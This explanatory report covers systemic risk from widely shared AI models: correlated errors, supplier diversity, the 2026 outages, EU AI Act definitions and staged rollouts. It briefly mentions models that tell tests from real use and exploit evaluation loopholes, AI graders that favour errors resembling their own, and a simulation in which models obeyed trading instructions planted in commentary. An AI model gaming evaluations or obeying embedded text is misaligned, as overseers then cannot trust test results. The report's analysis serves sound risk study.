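# Institutional practices that limit systemic risk from widely deployed AI systems

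## Why widely deployed AI systems can fail together

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads or strikes so widely that a whole sector or society stops functioning normally. Economists developed the idea for banks, where one collapse can cause others. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence because many organisations now rely on a handful of models. A hospital that summarises patient notes, a bank that screens payments and a school that drafts letters to parents may all use the same model, even if they have no other connection. A fault in that model can then affect all of them within the same minute.

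A developer is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or operations. Deployers far outnumber developers. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors financial stability in the EU, observes that thousands of companies use AI that traces back to very few providers. The study attributes this to the cost of building and maintaining the underlying systems.

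The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, says that reliance on a small number of AI models creates "single points of failure". These models, most of them from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that together affect billions of people, and a fault in one model can pass to every application that depends on it. Developers and regulators struggle to see the full range of those applications, which makes thorough testing before release very hard. Repairs after release are also difficult because they disrupt the services that run on the model. The previous edition (2025) found little research on how to predict or mitigate such failures.

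### The layers that AI systems share

An AI product depends on several layers, each of which a deployer may share with thousands of others. The lowest layer is the data centre, the building that houses the chips. A power cut there stops every model running on them. The next layer is the cloud, the rented computing service through which developers and deployers use those chips, including its logins, storage and network connections. The layer above that is the model itself, and a bias or security hole in the model appears in every product built on it.

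Other shared layers are less visible. Different developers train their models on much the same text and images, so rival models can learn the same errors. An update to a model, or to the code around it, can change the behaviour of every customer's system at once. Models also rely on information they receive while in use, such as news, search results and market prices. If that information is false, even a sound model can give a wrong answer, and so can every other model that uses it.

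A common cause is a shared element, such as a model, a data centre or a false input, that makes separate systems fail together. The resulting failures are correlated, meaning they happen together more often than they would by chance. Removing one common cause leaves any others in place. For example, if a retailer buys models from two developers that rent computers in the same building, one power cut stops both models.

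Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. A version of it existed in finance long before language models. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers all learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that the four largest suppliers of financial risk-management software hold more than half of that market. They worry that AI will make this herding worse, and that the usual stress tests, which trace what banks owe one another, do not capture herding well.

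### Three routes to joint failure

The simplest way for AI systems to fail together is for a component they share to break. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a hub with spokes, where trouble at the hub affects every firm connected to it, even if those firms have no dealings with one another. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to fix each one by hand. That failure did not involve AI, but an AI developer that pushes a bad update to all its customers at once could cause the same kind of failure.

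AI systems can also fail together while every component is working, because separate models can make the same mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces this to the large overlap in training data, and warns that the effect may grow as developers train models on text that other models wrote. Such failures are hard to notice because each deployer sees an ordinary error and has no way of knowing that its competitors' systems made the same one around the same time.

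*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market that tested the effect of a shared false input. Language models traded a single asset alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. When the models read mixed, generic commentary, they kept the price closer to the asset's true value than the noise traders did alone. In another test, every model read eight comments per round from a common pool, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With models doing all the trading, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times the gap in a market of only noise traders. Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily models obey instructions in the text they read,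 and each market contained only one model family.

AI systems can also fail together by setting each other off. One program's output becomes another's input, and a small disturbance grows as it passes along. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another's sales briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of value from American markets. Prices recovered quickly, and Cecchetti and colleagues judge that flash crashes have so far done limited damage to the financial system. They think AI could spread such reactions beyond high-speed traders. Failures can also cross sectors. A failed AI system in a power grid or telephone network could paralyse digital payments, turning a technical fault into a financial crisis.

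*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, similarly sorts the losses that could hit many policyholders at once into those caused by a single point of failure, a shared outside trigger, or interactions between AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering questions). The outside trigger need not be technical. For example, a single appeal court ruling that widens liability for AI can raise the expected losses of many firms that otherwise have nothing in common.

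In practice, these routes to joint failure overlap. Ross and colleagues attribute the Flash Crash partly to algorithms that followed similar rules, so that their similar behaviour and their reactions to one another reinforced each other. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because they call for different remedies. A backup supplier works well when a component breaks, but poorly when systems make the same mistake, because the backup may make it too. A chain reaction calls for a way to interrupt it, such as a limit on how fast automated systems may act.

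### A hundred firms

Suppose a hundred firms each use an AI system, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, an average of one system fails per day. No systems fail on 37% of days, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years.

Suppose instead that all hundred firms rely on one component and that it causes every failure. Each firm still has a failure on 1% of days, and the average is still one firm a day. But all hundred now fail at once on three or four days a year, and none fail on the other days. No firm could distinguish this case from the previous one using only its own records.

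A hundred failures on one day do more harm to society than a hundred failures spread over a hundred days. When one hospital loses its AI system, its neighbours can take some of its patients and the supplier can send its best engineers. If all the hospitals lose it at once, neither they nor the supplier have capacity to spare. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve staff writing in their own name, describe financial stability as similarly dependent on other institutions absorbing the shock when one errs. A fault common to all of them removes that protection.

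Real sectors lie between the two extremes. If half of each firm's failures come from the shared component and half are independent, all hundred firms fail together on about two days a year, which is much closer to the second extreme than to the first.

### Why adding more systems stops helping

A formula describes the whole range. Take N systems, each of which makes errors, and ask how much their average error varies from one occasion to the next. Ross and colleagues use the standard result:

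Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of systems. σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of a single system's error, which measures how widely that error scatters around its mean and is taken to be the same for every system. ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two systems. It is 0 when one system's error carries no information about another's, and 1 when they always err together and by the same amount. The result comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) pairwise terms of ρσ², then dividing by N².

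Adding systems shrinks only the term divided by N, because unrelated errors cancel. With a hundred systems and ρ = 0, the variance is 0.01σ², a hundredth of a single system's. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.505σ². A thousand systems would reduce that only to 0.5005σ², and no number of systems would bring it below 0.5σ². The mixed case above, in which half of each firm's failures were shared, corresponds to a ρ of almost exactly 0.5. For the seven language models that Ross and colleagues tested on trading decisions, the lower limit was also about half the variance of a single model.

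Ross and colleagues split each trading agent's error into three parts: one common to its model family, one common to all agents because they share the same environment, and one specific to the agent. Between agents from different families, the correlation ρ equals the variance due to the shared environment divided by the total variance. Mixing families therefore removes only the correlation that comes from sharing a model family. A sector that buys from five developers still has any correlation that comes from everyone reading the same news.

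The formula treats ρ as fixed, but in a chain reaction one failure raises the chance of the next, so the correlation rises during the crisis. Two sectors with the same ρ can also have very different worst days, because variance does not describe the full distribution of outcomes.

### What makes up the loss

A second piece of arithmetic is helpful for sorting out what institutions can do about all this:

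Expected loss = chance of a shared fault × share of users reached × harm per user-hour × hours until contained

This gives an expected loss per user, averaged over the whole user base. In a hypothetical example, a service with 50 million users has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a year. If the fault would reach 40% of users and cause each of them €5 of harm per hour for the ten hours it takes to contain, the expected loss is €0.40 per user per year, or €20 million in total. In a year when the fault occurs, the loss is €1 billion. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a similar expression from the one banks use for bad loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much it can affect.

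Testing before release and incident reporting both lower the chance of a fault. Incident reports let one firm repair a flaw that another has already encountered. They are most valuable when they include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because firms can then learn about a flaw before it causes such harm.

A staged rollout limits the share of users that a fault can reach. The developer releases a model or update to a small group first and widens access only if it passes checks. A fault that appears while 1% of users have the update has a fortieth of the reach in the example. When deployers in a sector choose different suppliers, they also reduce the share that any one fault can reach, although having more suppliers raises the chance that at least one will fail.

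Failover, the switch to a backup system or supplier when the main one fails, reduces the harm per user-hour. So does keeping staff who can still do the work by hand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep such a backup ready with another provider. Monitoring reduces the hours until containment by helping people notice the failure sooner. Rollback, in which the developer replaces a new version with the previous one, shortens the repair.

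In some countries, regulators can designate a supplier as a critical third party if so many financial firms depend on it that it warrants direct oversight. They can then press the supplier on its testing, recovery times and notices to customers.

Multiplying the four quantities assumes that they do not move together, but they often do. The fault that reaches the most users may also take the longest to repair, and harm per user-hour rises as more users compete for the same alternatives. In both cases the true loss is larger than the product of the averages. Some harm also does not accumulate by the hour. For example, a quick rollback will not recover a payment that has gone to a thief. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if an action is irreversible and no review can intercept it in time, detection cannot substitute for prevention, however fast it is. Their result depends heavily on the second condition,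 which is an assumption of their model, and they describe their numerical parameters as illustrative.

A deployer that joins its competitors in using the most capable model gets a better model, but it also makes their failures more correlated. Most of the resulting harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on others and so does not enter the deployer's own calculation.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

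In finance, systemic risk is the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts", a standard definition cited in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026). EU financial law similarly refers to disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy.

The EU's AI Act mainly uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. It defines the term as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose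 AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. Developers whose models fall under the definition have extra duties to manage risk. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

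Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act wrongly ties systemic risk to the capabilities of a single model, whereas researchers who study financial crises look for danger in the connections between institutions. A training threshold can therefore exclude a small model embedded in critical infrastructure and include a large one that hardly anybody uses. The word "specific" adds to the problem. After considering several readings, they conclude that, as the law stands, a risk counts only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Fabricated answers fit this definition badly because newer models generally fabricate less, even though widespread reliance on these models could spread falsehoods through many institutions at once. A model can also cease to count as systemic because a rival has overtaken it, even if its users and faults have not changed.

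They also object to the requirement of an impact on the EU market, which fits economic damage better than damage to rights or elections, and to the code of practice that accompanies the Act. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. They propose defining systemic risk broadly and stating separately which models carry the legal duties. They accept that a threshold can be sensible policy, since it spares small companies and gives a clear rule, but they reject the inference that models below it pose no systemic risk.

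The criticism of the capability test is persuasive for the failures described here. A payments assistant built on an ageing, modest model and used by half of a country's banks would be systemic in the financial sense but could easily fall outside the Act's definition. That definition does mention reach, and the Commission can designate models below the training threshold on other criteria, but only if it finds their capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The alternative that Hacker and colleagues propose also has a difficulty, because it counts discrimination, fabricated information and carbon emissions as systemic, and all of these can build up for years while every system involved keeps running normally.

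## Using different models and suppliers

An organisation that relies on one AI model can arrange a second from another developer. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave companies this advice in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, after three large AI services failed on the same morning in September 2026. A second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first one is down, or avoids the first one's errors. This depends on what the two suppliers share, which is often more than customers would expect from their different brand names.

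### Setting up a second supplier

The organisation starts by mapping its dependencies. It lists every product and process that uses an AI model, including models inside software it has bought, and traces each one down through the model version and the cloud account to the data centre and the network. The upper part of the map often reveals unexpected overlaps, such as a customer-service tool and a document-search tool from different vendors that both call the same model. The organisation can fill in that part from its contracts, but it has to ask its suppliers about the lower part, and they may not answer.

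An institution's map of its AI suppliers needs to include the infrastructure providers those suppliers depend on. OpenAI (2026) traced almost seven hours of errors during an outage on 23 July 2026 to an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system had removed network routes from more equipment than intended. After the first recovery, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic began dropping legitimate requests, which caused a second wave of errors. OpenAI did not name the provider, so a customer could not check whether its backup supplier used the same one.

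A buyer's backup can be the same model on a second cloud or a model from another developer. Several clouds often offer the same model. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available through Amazon and Google as well as from Anthropic. A second cloud protects against trouble at the first, but any flaw in the model remains. A rival developer's model avoids that flaw but may run in the same data center as the first model. Instructions tuned for one model often work less well on another, so the buyer also has to test the backup, usually by running past requests with known good answers through both models.

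Most organisations then put a small program, often called a gateway, between their applications and their suppliers. The gateway sends each request to the main model, and if the model returns an error or does not respond within a set time, it sends the request to the backup. After several failures in a row, the gateway stops trying the main model for a while so that requests do not queue for a service that is down. It then sends a few trial requests to check whether the model has recovered. Some organisations permanently send a fifth of their traffic to the backup so that they can see every day that it works.

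None of this catches a fluent wrong answer, because the main model returns it promptly and without an error code. To catch one, the gateway must send the same request to both models and compare the results. That roughly doubles the bill and reveals only the errors on which the models disagree.

The last step is to rehearse switching to a backup model. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Employees should then be able to finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers. A failed rehearsal can expose missing permissions, incompatible software or context that did not carry over to the backup.

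As a hypothetical example, a supplier that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If a customer adds a second supplier that is equally reliable and fully independent, and the switch between them always works, the customer is without service for only about 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a layer they share, such as a data centre, both are down together for about nine and a half hours. If the switch also fails one time in ten, the customer loses almost eight more hours. A second supplier is still well worth having, but an untested switch can add nearly as much downtime as a shared data centre.

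These figures also depend on the assumption that the backup has enough spare capacity. Suppose three suppliers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, and the largest one fails. If all its customers switch to the other two, their combined load doubles. A backup that worked in every rehearsal may still fail when so many customers switch at once.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software in the 1970s and 1980s. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both should fail on only one input in a million. The most optimistic reliability estimates for this approach came from multiplying failure rates in this way.

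John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as independence would predict, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

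Without copying from one another, the students made mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem, such as geometry where a computer's limited precision changes the answer. The experiment used students and a single problem, so its tenfold figure does not carry over to other software, but it does show that programs written separately can share mistakes. Multiplying the programs' individual failure rates therefore gave too low an estimate of how often they would fail together. Voting still helped. In a later analysis of the same programs, Knight and Leveson found that groups of three failed, on average, less than a tenth as often as single programs.

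Toups, Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial AI in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They used 11 datasets to compare image, speech and text classifiers sold by different companies. In every setting, all the systems failed on some of the same inputs, and this happened more often than it would if their errors were independent. When a company improved its classifier, it mostly fixed errors on inputs that a competitor's system already classified correctly, so a person whom every system misheard was likely to remain misheard. Those classifiers were narrower than today's language models, which developers train on much larger and more heavily overlapping text datasets.

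### How often language models make the same mistake

Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right, so their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of shared faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions).

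When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from guessing among three wrong options. On the Hugging Face collection, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Some of the excess may come from the questions, since models with nothing else in common will tend to choose the same tempting wrong option, just as hard geometry led Knight and Leveson's students to make similar errors. The reason makes little difference to a deployer that relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

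Kim and colleagues also found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement of a direct relationship between the two. A buyer who picked that pair for diversity would have gained almost no diversity on these questions.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a labour market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would receive no interview. If they all used one model with one fixed ranking, 75% would receive none. When each firm picked one of the models at random, the share fell to about 20%. Some of these rejections may be correct, since some applicants are unsuitable for the job.

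Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy across all answers, right and wrong:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement on a question is found by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the products. If one model puts 70% on the first of two options and the other puts 60% on it, their agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For example, two fully confident models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 65% of them. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers given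 with full confidence.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that the result could not come from companies building one model from another. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, the kind firms mostly buy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise. The tests were all multiple-choice, and the data cannot show why more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

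Ross and colleagues, whose simulated market appeared in the previous section, found the same trend in a task without fixed answers. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend and analysts' opinions. After removing each model's own response to the price gap, they correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models and found higher correlations in more capable pairs. The previous section's lower limit of about half of a single model's variance (0.010 against 0.021) comes from this test.

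None of the three studies covers the models that firms were buying by autumn 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1. If the trend has continued, those models make even more similar errors, but nobody has published a measurement of this. The two multiple-choice studies also draw on the same Hugging Face collection, so their results are not fully independent.

### Whether the developer matters

Two studies differ on whether models from the same developer make more similar errors than models from different developers, which matters to a buyer choosing a backup. Kim and colleagues found that, with the models' accuracy held constant, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face collection and by 2.2 points on Helm. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect and concluded that buying from more providers "does not address the dominant driver".

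Sample size explains much of the conflict. An appendix to the Ross paper lists eight models, two from each of four developers, and the test used seven. Only three of the 21 pairs can therefore have shared a developer, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The Hugging Face collection yields more than 60,000 pairs. Among the 190 pairs formed by the 20 models that rated CVs, Kim and colleagues also found an effect that was not statistically significant, although its estimated size was close to the one on Helm. A real effect that is too small to detect reliably in small samples would produce this pattern.

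The tasks and measures also differ. A wrong answer to a factual question is clearly an error, but Ross and colleagues correlated any trading behaviour that the price gap did not explain, and some of that may have been sensible, such as a reaction to a trend. Two models from one company could share gaps in factual knowledge without sharing a trading style.

The evidence is mixed on how much capability affects shared errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair. This is about six times the effect of sharing a developer, and it supports Ross and colleagues. On the Hugging Face collection, the same gain in accuracy added only 5 points, less than sharing a developer and less than sharing a basic design, which added 7.6 points. These results suggest that changing developers reduces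 shared errors by only a few percentage points, and that the best models will resemble one another whoever makes them.

A buyer could consider a weaker backup model if its errors differ more from those of the main model. Suppose two equally good models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, and a firm averages their estimates. The error variance of the average is then 0.75 times that of a single model. If the firm replaces one of them with a model whose error variance is 30% higher but whose correlation with the other is only 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.69. The advantage disappears once the replacement's variance is about 50% higher. This example applies to forecasts, which a firm can average. A backup that has to take over the whole job during an outage needs to be good by itself.

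### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026 (Pacific time), Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about 80 minutes. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages of a single service are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

Anthropic reported errors in several Claude models at 6:23 a.m., and SpaceXAI's Grok went down at about 6:30. OpenAI's trouble with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex began at 7:43. Claude had recovered by 9:16 and Grok shortly after 10:00. Ticong calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery. However, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI put a fix in place at about 8:17 and later had more errors. Counting only OpenAI's first period of errors, the overlap was about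 34 minutes.

SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), it did not name the partners or say what had gone wrong at the site. Anthropic attributed its outage to an infrastructure issue and did not say whether it was related to the Memphis outage. OpenAI blamed a routing error.

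ITPro reported in May that Anthropic had signed a deal worth billions of dollars with its competitor SpaceX to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, which makes a shared cause plausible. Anthropic also rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, as one would expect if Anthropic could shift work to other sites. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and neither company has confirmed the link.

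OpenAI's failure is harder to connect with the others. It began more than an hour later, and ITPro found no reported downtime at Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's clouds. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, said its services were normal. Some people speculated on social media that users had fled to ChatGPT from the other two and overloaded it. That would have been a chain reaction like the one in the capacity example above, but OpenAI didn't mention a surge in its explanation. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence or reflected an unseen shared dependency. No one has publicly confirmed a common cause for the three outages.

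The overlap by itself is weak evidence against coincidence, because the odds of a chance overlap depend heavily on the outage rate. If each service had a two-hour outage once every ten days, at random times, all three would overlap about once in 130 years. With an outage every three days, they would overlap once in three and a half years. Outages also do not occur at random times, since engineers make changes and traffic peaks during working hours.

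If a failure at the Memphis data centre did take down both Claude and Grok, it would take much less coincidence for ChatGPT to be down at the same time as both. The chance that a separate two-hour ChatGPT outage would overlap a given three-hour failure is about 2% with the lower outage rate and 7% with the higher one. When two suppliers share a data centre, an ordinary outage at a third can therefore leave a customer of all three with no working service.

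Organisations that had bought from both OpenAI and Anthropic faced problems with both suppliers that morning, whatever the cause. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a notice on the university's service-status page, recorded a widespread OpenAI outage and added at 8:29 a.m., two hours after Anthropic's first report, that Claude was also having problems. Dai told ITPro that companies cannot judge how likely such a failure is to recur while suppliers leave its causes unclear. He called for dependency maps that include the infrastructure AI providers rely on.

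### Whether redundancy and detection can lower the shared risk

Ross and colleagues describe the shared part of the variance as a floor that diversification alone cannot remove. This floor, ρσ² in the formula from the previous section, stays fixed only while a firm adds more systems of the same kind. A firm can lower it by reducing the correlation between errors or their size, so the floor does not rule out using redundancy or detection to lower the shared part of the risk.

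Adding a backup makes failures less correlated when the backup works differently from the language models already in use. For example, a fixed rule that blocks any payment above €10,000 without a matching invoice shares no training data with a language model, nor does a clerk who can do the work by hand. These backups help only with the cases they can handle. Adding a third language model of similar quality will usually reduce the correlation much less.

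Detection reduces the size of errors. If a check catches mistakes early enough to halve every system's error, the variance of each system's error falls to a quarter, and so does the floor on the variance of their combined error. The correlation between the systems does not change, so they still fail together, but their failures do less damage.

The claim is strongest when the detector is a language model. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' actual accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a marking model overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Comparing two models' outputs also misses shared errors. At the 60% agreement rate measured on Helm, a comparison would miss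 three out of five cases in which both models are wrong, though it would catch every case in which only one is wrong.

False information that reaches every system is a harder problem. In the simulated market from the previous section, every order pushed the price towards its true value when the commentary was neutral. With the misleading comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

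Ross and colleagues argue that mixing model families would not have helped, because every model read from the same pool of comments. Their framework implies this for any error that affects all families equally. But each simulated market contained only one family, so they did not test a mixture, and the gap between 42% and 68% shows that the families did not respond equally. The comments also reached the models in a form that a careful firm would check before accepting. Using separate sources of information, or verifying a claim before a model acts on it, directly reduces this kind of shared error. Differences in the traders' positions might also reduce it. In the simulation, all the traders started with the same holdings, and many reached their limits on cash or stock at about the same time.

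### What a second supplier covers

The table compares three ways of arranging a backup, assuming that the switch works and the backup has spare capacity.

| Fault | Same model through a second cloud, at another site | Rival model in the same data centre | Rival model in a separate data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut or network failure at one site | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Fault in the developer's own login or routing systems | Usually covered | Covered | Covered |
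| Developer's bad change to the model | Not covered if both clouds receive it | Covered | Covered |
| Mistake that most models make | Not covered | Slightly reduced | Slightly reduced |
| False information that every model reads | Not covered | Untested | Untested |

An outage at OpenAI on 25 July 2026 shows the value of having a second supplier. OpenAI (2026) explained that one of its configuration updates was incompatible with an internal service. The update broke logins and other functions for 51 minutes, then for another 34 minutes when it was released again by mistake. This fault could not have affected other developers' models, so a customer with a working way to switch to one of them would have lost little more than the time the switch took.

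The lower rows matter most where the AI system makes judgements, such as screening job applicants or approving loans. A firm that uses AI this way may go years without a long outage and still make the same mistakes as its competitors every day. A gateway that checks only for error codes will never switch in response to those mistakes.

Insurers have a particular interest in whether different AI systems can fail together, since they can be liable for many clients' losses at once. In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St.Gallen published a joint report on this risk. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses and that failures could spread across whole industries. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that separate providers may share infrastructure,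 data and decision-making characteristics, among other things. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) also reports that similar data and decision rules can make different systems fail in comparable ways.

Rosanes (2026) points out in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* that an insurer's losses can spread even among clients that use different providers. An insurer that priced a hundred such policies as separate risks could estimate losses correctly in an average year and still be badly short of money in the worst one. A sector can have a similar problem even when every firm has arranged a backup. If most firms choose the same main supplier and the same second one, each firm's dependency map shows two suppliers, but the sector as a whole still depends on the same two.

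## Releasing models and updates in stages

When a sector depends on one or two AI developers, how they release a change determines how many firms a faulty one reaches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that over 80% of deployments rely on just three developers. With a staged rollout, a developer can find a fault while few customers have the new version. This works well for faults that appear quickly and are easy to recognise, but much less well for those that are slow to appear or hard to recognise.

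### From internal use to general release

A developer usually gives a new version first to its own employees, who use it for their ordinary work. It might leave this stage after a week without a serious fault, provided its scores on a standard set of tests have not dropped. Selected outsiders try it next, including specialists asked to provoke dangerous behaviour. After fixing the serious problems they find, the developer sends the new version perhaps 1% of live traffic and compares its errors and complaints with those of the old version. If the new version does no worse over a set period, the share rises to 5%, then 25%, then 100%, with a pause at each step.

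The developer should write down these conditions before the trial starts, because people who have spent months on a model, or who have a competitor's launch to match, will be tempted to explain away a bad result. One named person needs the authority to stop the rollout at any hour without first persuading the team that built the model. Software that monitors live traffic can also stop the rollout when errors pass a set limit.

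Trials with real users have become more important because pre-release tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.

A developer can limit a release by number of users, by type of user or by capability. A random 1% of users gives a fair sample of ordinary use. A release to one type of user, such as security professionals, keeps out most people who would abuse the model and reaches people who can describe faults well. However, these users do not use the model as the public would. To limit capability, the developer gives everyone the model without some of its functions. For example, an AI agent might prepare payments for a month before the developer lets it send them.

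### How long a trial has to run

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of interactions, and each interaction is independent of the others. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in n interactions is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single interaction does not trigger the fault, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of n interactions does. If a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 interactions, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% after 10,000 interactions and 95% after 30,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of seeing a fault takes about 3/p interactions.

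The table shows how many failures users would encounter if a service handling a million interactions a day detected this fault after 30,000 interactions and took another day to react.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Time to detect the fault | Failures before detection | Failures while reacting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43 minutes | 3 | 100 | 103 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 3 | 10 | 13 |
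| 1% | 3 days | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 3 | 0.1 | about 3 |

About three failures happen before detection in every row, because 30,000 interactions contain three on average. A small trial reduces the number of further failures during the day it takes to react. Cutting the trial from 1% to 0.1% of traffic therefore prevents less than one more failure, while detection takes a month instead of three days. A team that could react in an hour would limit a full launch to about seven failures, so a fast rollback provides much of the protection of a small trial.

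The calculation assumes that somebody recognises the fault the first time it occurs. This is optimistic because an AI model's wrong answers often look like right ones. If people recognise only one failure in ten, detection takes 300,000 interactions. The 1% rollout then runs for 30 days before anyone notices and causes about 31 failures, compared with 130 for a full launch. It therefore reduces failures about fourfold, rather than about 25-fold.

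Many faults also make an existing problem slightly more common, so a single occurrence doesn't show that the new version is worse. Suppose the old version gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and the new one 1.1%. The developer needs about 163,000 interactions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A 1% trial would take 16 days to collect that many with the new version.

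### Updates that skip the stages

The update that crashed CrowdStrike customers' Windows computers in July 2024 did not go through the company's existing staged release process. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two release channels. New program code went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Files used to recognise new kinds of attack went to customers after automated checks, without a staged rollout, so that the company could respond quickly to new threats.

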